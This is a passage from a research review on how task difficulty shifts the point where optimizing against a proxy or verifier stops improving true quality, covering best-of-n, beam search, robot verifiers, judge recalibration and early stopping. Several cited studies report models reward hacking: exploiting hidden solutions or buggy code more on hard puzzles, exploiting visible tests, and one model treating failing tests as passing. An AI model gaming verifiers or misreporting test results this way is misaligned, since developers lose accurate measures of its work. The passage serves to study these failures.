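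The training method may explain part of the difference from earlier results. Kordi and colleagues trained models to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several training methods on planning problems of different sizes. Training on small problems improved results on large ones with every method except this kind of imitation, and reinforcement learning generalized best.

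Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are difficult for models. In one set of grade-school math problems, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models. In a set of competition problems, the correlation was −0.08. Developers therefore can't assume that school grades or expert ratings rank tasks by how difficult they are for a proxy.

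### Reward hacking on harder tasks

If models cheat more on hard tasks, the threshold at which a proxy stops being trustworthy may come earlier on those tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models three puzzles, each at five difficulty levels. The models could also access a simulated file system containing a hidden solution and source code with a bug they could exploit. A program recorded every use of the solution or the bug, so the researchers did not need a judge to identify cheating.

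For most pairs of model and puzzle, the share of runs with cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Each model played each puzzle only ten times per level, so the individual rates are very uncertain. If a model cheats in three of ten runs, its true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 60%. The repeated pattern across models and puzzles is stronger evidence than any single rate.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and Stein (2026) offer a possible mechanism in *Breaking Bad*. They used everyday stories to find a pattern in models' internal activity that strengthens as a task goes badly. On difficult or impossible programming tasks, the pattern grew stronger over the turns before a model cheated. Weakening it moderately made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, but weakening it further led the model to interpret failing tests as passing. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished cheating from honest success but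 not from honest failure, so it would be a poor way to detect cheating in that model.

Hard tasks can also make cheating harder. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to exploit visible tests did so less often on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval set. The paper suggests that the exploit was harder to carry out on the more complex problems. Roth and colleagues' models, by contrast, could use the same hidden solution however hard the puzzle was.

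None of these experiments measured true quality at several levels of optimization pressure, so they don't locate a threshold. But the threshold can come at lower pressure on hard tasks even if a model exploits the verifier no more often. Suppose 2% of a model's answers exploit a flaw in the verifier, whatever the difficulty of the task. If the model solves 60% of easy tasks, about 3% of its accepted answers are wrong. If it solves only 2% of hard tasks, half are wrong. In the simulation by Moya and colleagues, a difference of about that size in the starting share turned a steady gain in correctness into a steady loss.

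### Turning points that move with the task

The threshold doesn't always come earlier on harder tasks. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) compared best-of-n with beam search on MATH problems. Beam search builds several answers step by step, scores the partial answers with a reward model and continues only from the best. This optimizes against the reward model more strongly than best-of-n, which only chooses among finished answers.

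The paper divided the problems into five levels by difficulty for the model and used up to 256 samples. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the number of samples grew. On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-n. On the hardest level, neither method made much progress. The average over all levels hid these differences, because the two methods performed about equally well overall with many samples.

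The paper's explanation is that the reward model already scores answers to easy problems well, so more search mainly amplifies its remaining errors. On harder problems, the language model rarely finds a correct answer on its own, so the reward model's guidance helps more. In the best-of-n curve, α may grow with difficulty over part of the range. A developer who reused the limit from the easiest problems would stop searching too early on those of medium difficulty.

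Beam search has looked less useful on newer models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that in two groups of models, accuracy fell steadily as the search widened, and in a third it levelled off or fell. So the difficulty pattern from 2024 may not apply to current models.

The turning point also differs between robot tasks. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that controls a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short action sequences, and a verifier predicted their results and chose one. They added errors to the verifier, for example by making its simulated arm respond too strongly. They tested 60 combinations of task and difficulty level, with ten attempts per combination for every setting.

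The table shows how often the robot completed a task without breaking a safety rule. The researchers chose the cases in the last four rows because those cases showed the effect clearly.

| Tasks | Number of proposals | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% |
| Working near people, hardest level | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% |
| Avoiding obstacles, easiest level | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% |
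| Handing over a soda | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% |
| Placing a banana | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% |

The overall rate rose even though some tasks had passed their peak at 5 proposals and others at 30. Quality fell at both the easiest and the hardest level, so a developer could not have used the difficulty label to predict where it would fall.

The evidence for individual tasks is weak. Success on the soda task fell from five in ten to one in ten, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. Choosing the clearest cases also makes it more likely that their results are due to chance. With an accurate verifier, the overall success rate reached 49.8%, so the verifier's errors lowered it by about three points on average.

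Khattar and colleagues also tried to correct the verifier by changing the weights it gave to safety and progress. For the two errors in the simulated arm's movement, they chose the weights using three cases and applied them to the other 57. When the verifier's arm responded too strongly, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. When it responded too weakly, safe completion fell and the robot broke more safety rules. But on the hardest tasks near people, the new weights raised safe completion at 75 proposals from 70% to 86%. So a correction that works very well on some tasks can do little on others, or even make the results worse.

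### Moving a judge's scores to a new kind of task

Some developers treat an AI judge's score as a probability, for example by accepting every answer the judge rates at least 80% likely to be correct. If the judge is overconfident, they can use a formula to convert its scores into more accurate probabilities. This formula may fail on a new kind of task even if the judge still ranks answers well.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that converting scores to probabilities doesn't change the ranking if higher scores always get higher probabilities. A judge can therefore rank answers perfectly while its probabilities are badly wrong. For example, answers rated 80% likely to be correct might be correct 80% of the time on easy tasks but 40% on hard ones, even though higher-rated answers are still better in both cases. A cut-off of 80% would then accept mostly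 wrong answers on the hard tasks.

Researchers tested 13 judges on eight kinds of task, including math, programming and summarization. In 1,176 tests, they set the recalibration formula on one kind of task and applied it to another. The change in the share of correct answers between the two tasks only weakly predicted failure, with a correlation of 0.25 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. A formal test for rejecting a bad formula had only a 13% chance of detecting failure, even with 1,024 labels.

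A simple correction fitted on just 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a different correction fitted on the old task. Part of this difference may come from the choice of correction. The tests also compared kinds of task rather than levels of difficulty, with only 40 questions of each kind.

Afrin and Shihab prove that developers can't guarantee good recalibration if they have labelled answers from the old task but only unlabelled answers from the new one. They describe two possible new tasks with the same answers and judge scores but different correct labels. Whatever formula a developer chooses, its probabilities will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on average on one of these tasks. The proof has the same structure as Moya and colleagues' argument about training records, and the problem has the same solution. Developers need either some ground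 truth from the new task or a reason to believe that the two tasks are alike.

### The closest test of a transferred threshold

No published study seems to set a validity threshold on easy tasks and then test it on hard ones. Related work on search and robotics has similar gaps. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) notes that earlier studies showed that search can help but did not establish when it stops helping. Khattar and colleagues, citing a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour (*No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), say that researchers have barely explored how far a robot policy can be optimized before its score stops tracking the task.

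The closest experiment tested a different kind of threshold. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) studied when to interrupt a model's reasoning and take its current answer. Stopping early saves computation, but the model gets some questions wrong that it would have answered correctly if it had continued. They used labelled questions to set a threshold that should cause such errors on at most 5% of all questions. One method stopped after a fixed amount of reasoning, and another used a small classifier to judge whether the current answer looked final.

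Both methods lost at most 3.6% of questions on average on the task where their limit was set. When the limits were applied to other tasks, each method lost more than 5% of questions in 18 of the 44 pairs of old and new tasks, and the worst loss was 50.8%. The model lost 22.6% of questions when the fixed limit was moved from grade-school math to competition math.

Whether the fixed limit held depended most on the direction of the move. In 22 pairs, the model reasoned for longer on the new task than on the old one, and the limit failed in 17 of them. In the 22 opposite moves it failed only once, but it saved only 6.7% of the computation, while a limit set on the new task would have saved 24.3%. The classifier did no better overall, even though it could respond to each question separately. Making a limit depend on the output may therefore not be enough for it to hold on new tasks.

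Resetting the limit with labels from the new task brought the average loss below 5% in all 44 pairs. This takes at least 59 labelled questions, the same minimum as in the audit of best-of-n winners and for the same reason. With 25 or 50, the procedure could not approve any early stopping, so it let the model finish its reasoning.

These results suggest caution about reusing proxy thresholds, but the two problems differ in important ways. Dong and colleagues' limits stopped too soon on harder tasks, while the danger with a proxy is stopping too late. They could see from the length of the model's reasoning which way a limit was likely to fail, without checking any answers. A proxy has no comparably simple sign, because its scores don't show whether the threshold has moved.

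### Measuring thresholds at several levels of difficulty

A developer can measure the threshold at several levels of difficulty and extend the trend to levels too hard to check thoroughly. This assumes that the levels are in the right order, that the threshold changes smoothly between them, and that the trend continues beyond the last measurement.

The estimate becomes less precise the further the predicted level is from the measured ones. Suppose a developer measures the peak at levels 1, 2 and 3, fits a straight line and uses it to predict the peak at level 5. The prediction's standard error is 2.2 times that of each measurement, even if the trend is a straight line. The earlier parabola example used 600 checks to locate a peak to within about 0.3 in d. With that precision at each of the three levels, the developer would need 1,800 checks and could predict the peak at level 5 to within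 about 0.65. If the true peak is at d = 1, the prediction could plausibly fall between 0.35 and 1.65.

An abrupt change would be worse. An AI judge might follow every argument up to a certain length and then start to miss errors, and a trend based on short arguments would not predict this. The beam search results are another reason not to extend a trend, because the problems on which more search reduced accuracy were next to problems on which it helped.

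Small steps in difficulty are safer, since Kordi and colleagues found that generalization was strongest between neighbouring levels. But they ordered questions by how often models answered them correctly, which requires known answers. For tasks without known answers, developers have to rely on human ratings or a proxy's estimates of difficulty, and either may misorder the tasks.

Training a model on the same levels from easy to hard carries another risk, which is that reward hacking may start earlier. Deng and colleagues compared different orders for the programming problems in their experiments on reward hacking, and hacking took over earlier when training began with the easiest problems than in many of the alternatives. They suggest this happens because the hard problems all come at the end, when correct answers are rare and compete little with the exploits the model has already found.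 Four orders they selected with their simulator delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard ones. A developer can measure thresholds from easy to hard without training the model in that order.

### Checking a few outputs on hard tasks

A small number of checks on hard tasks can reveal a badly misplaced threshold. In the two-curve example, moving from d = 1 to d = 3 lowers quality on hard tasks by 0.60. With the same variance and error rates as in earlier calculations, a developer needs about 44 checks at each of the two points to detect this drop. If they drew prompts at random from a set in which one in ten was hard, they would need about 440 at each point to include that many hard ones. Choosing hard tasks deliberately and reporting their scores separately is therefore much more efficient.

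Finding the peak precisely takes far more work, because detecting the loss of 0.15 between d = 1 and d = 2 would take about 700 checks at each point. Developers with few labels can start at low pressure and increase it only while the checks on hard tasks show no large decline. If an expert needs 20 hours to check each output, even the 88 checks in the first comparison would take about ten months of work.

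This method also assumes that the checked tasks represent the ones the developer cares about. But experts can check only tasks they know how to judge, which are likely to be the easier of the hard tasks. Hase and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions nobody can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems.

### Leaving a safety margin

A developer who can't check hard tasks can stop well before the threshold measured on easy ones. In the two-curve example, stopping at d = 1.5, half the distance to the easy peak, gives a gain of 0.675 on easy tasks and 0.1125 on hard ones, each 75% of the best possible gain for those tasks. Halving d cuts the KL budget to a quarter, from 9 nats to 2.25.

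For curves of this shape, the gain returns to zero at twice the peak's distance. A developer who stops at half the easy-task peak's distance therefore does no harm on hard tasks as long as the hard-task peak is at least a quarter as far away as the easy-task peak. If the proxy is misleading on hard tasks from the start, no safety margin helps, and the developer should use the reference policy for those tasks.

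Reinforcement learning may need a larger margin than best-of-n. The peak of Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), depends exponentially on α/β. If this ratio falls from 3 on easy tasks to 1 on hard ones, the peak moves from d = 7.4 to d = 1. Stopping at half the easy peak's distance, d = 3.7, would then leave the model worse on hard tasks than before training. With the best-of-n curve, the same change in the ratio moves the peak only to a third of its former distance, and stopping halfway to the easy peak would still bring a gain on hard tasks. The developer therefore has to judge how far difficulty could move the threshold, and can only guess without ground truth from hard tasks.
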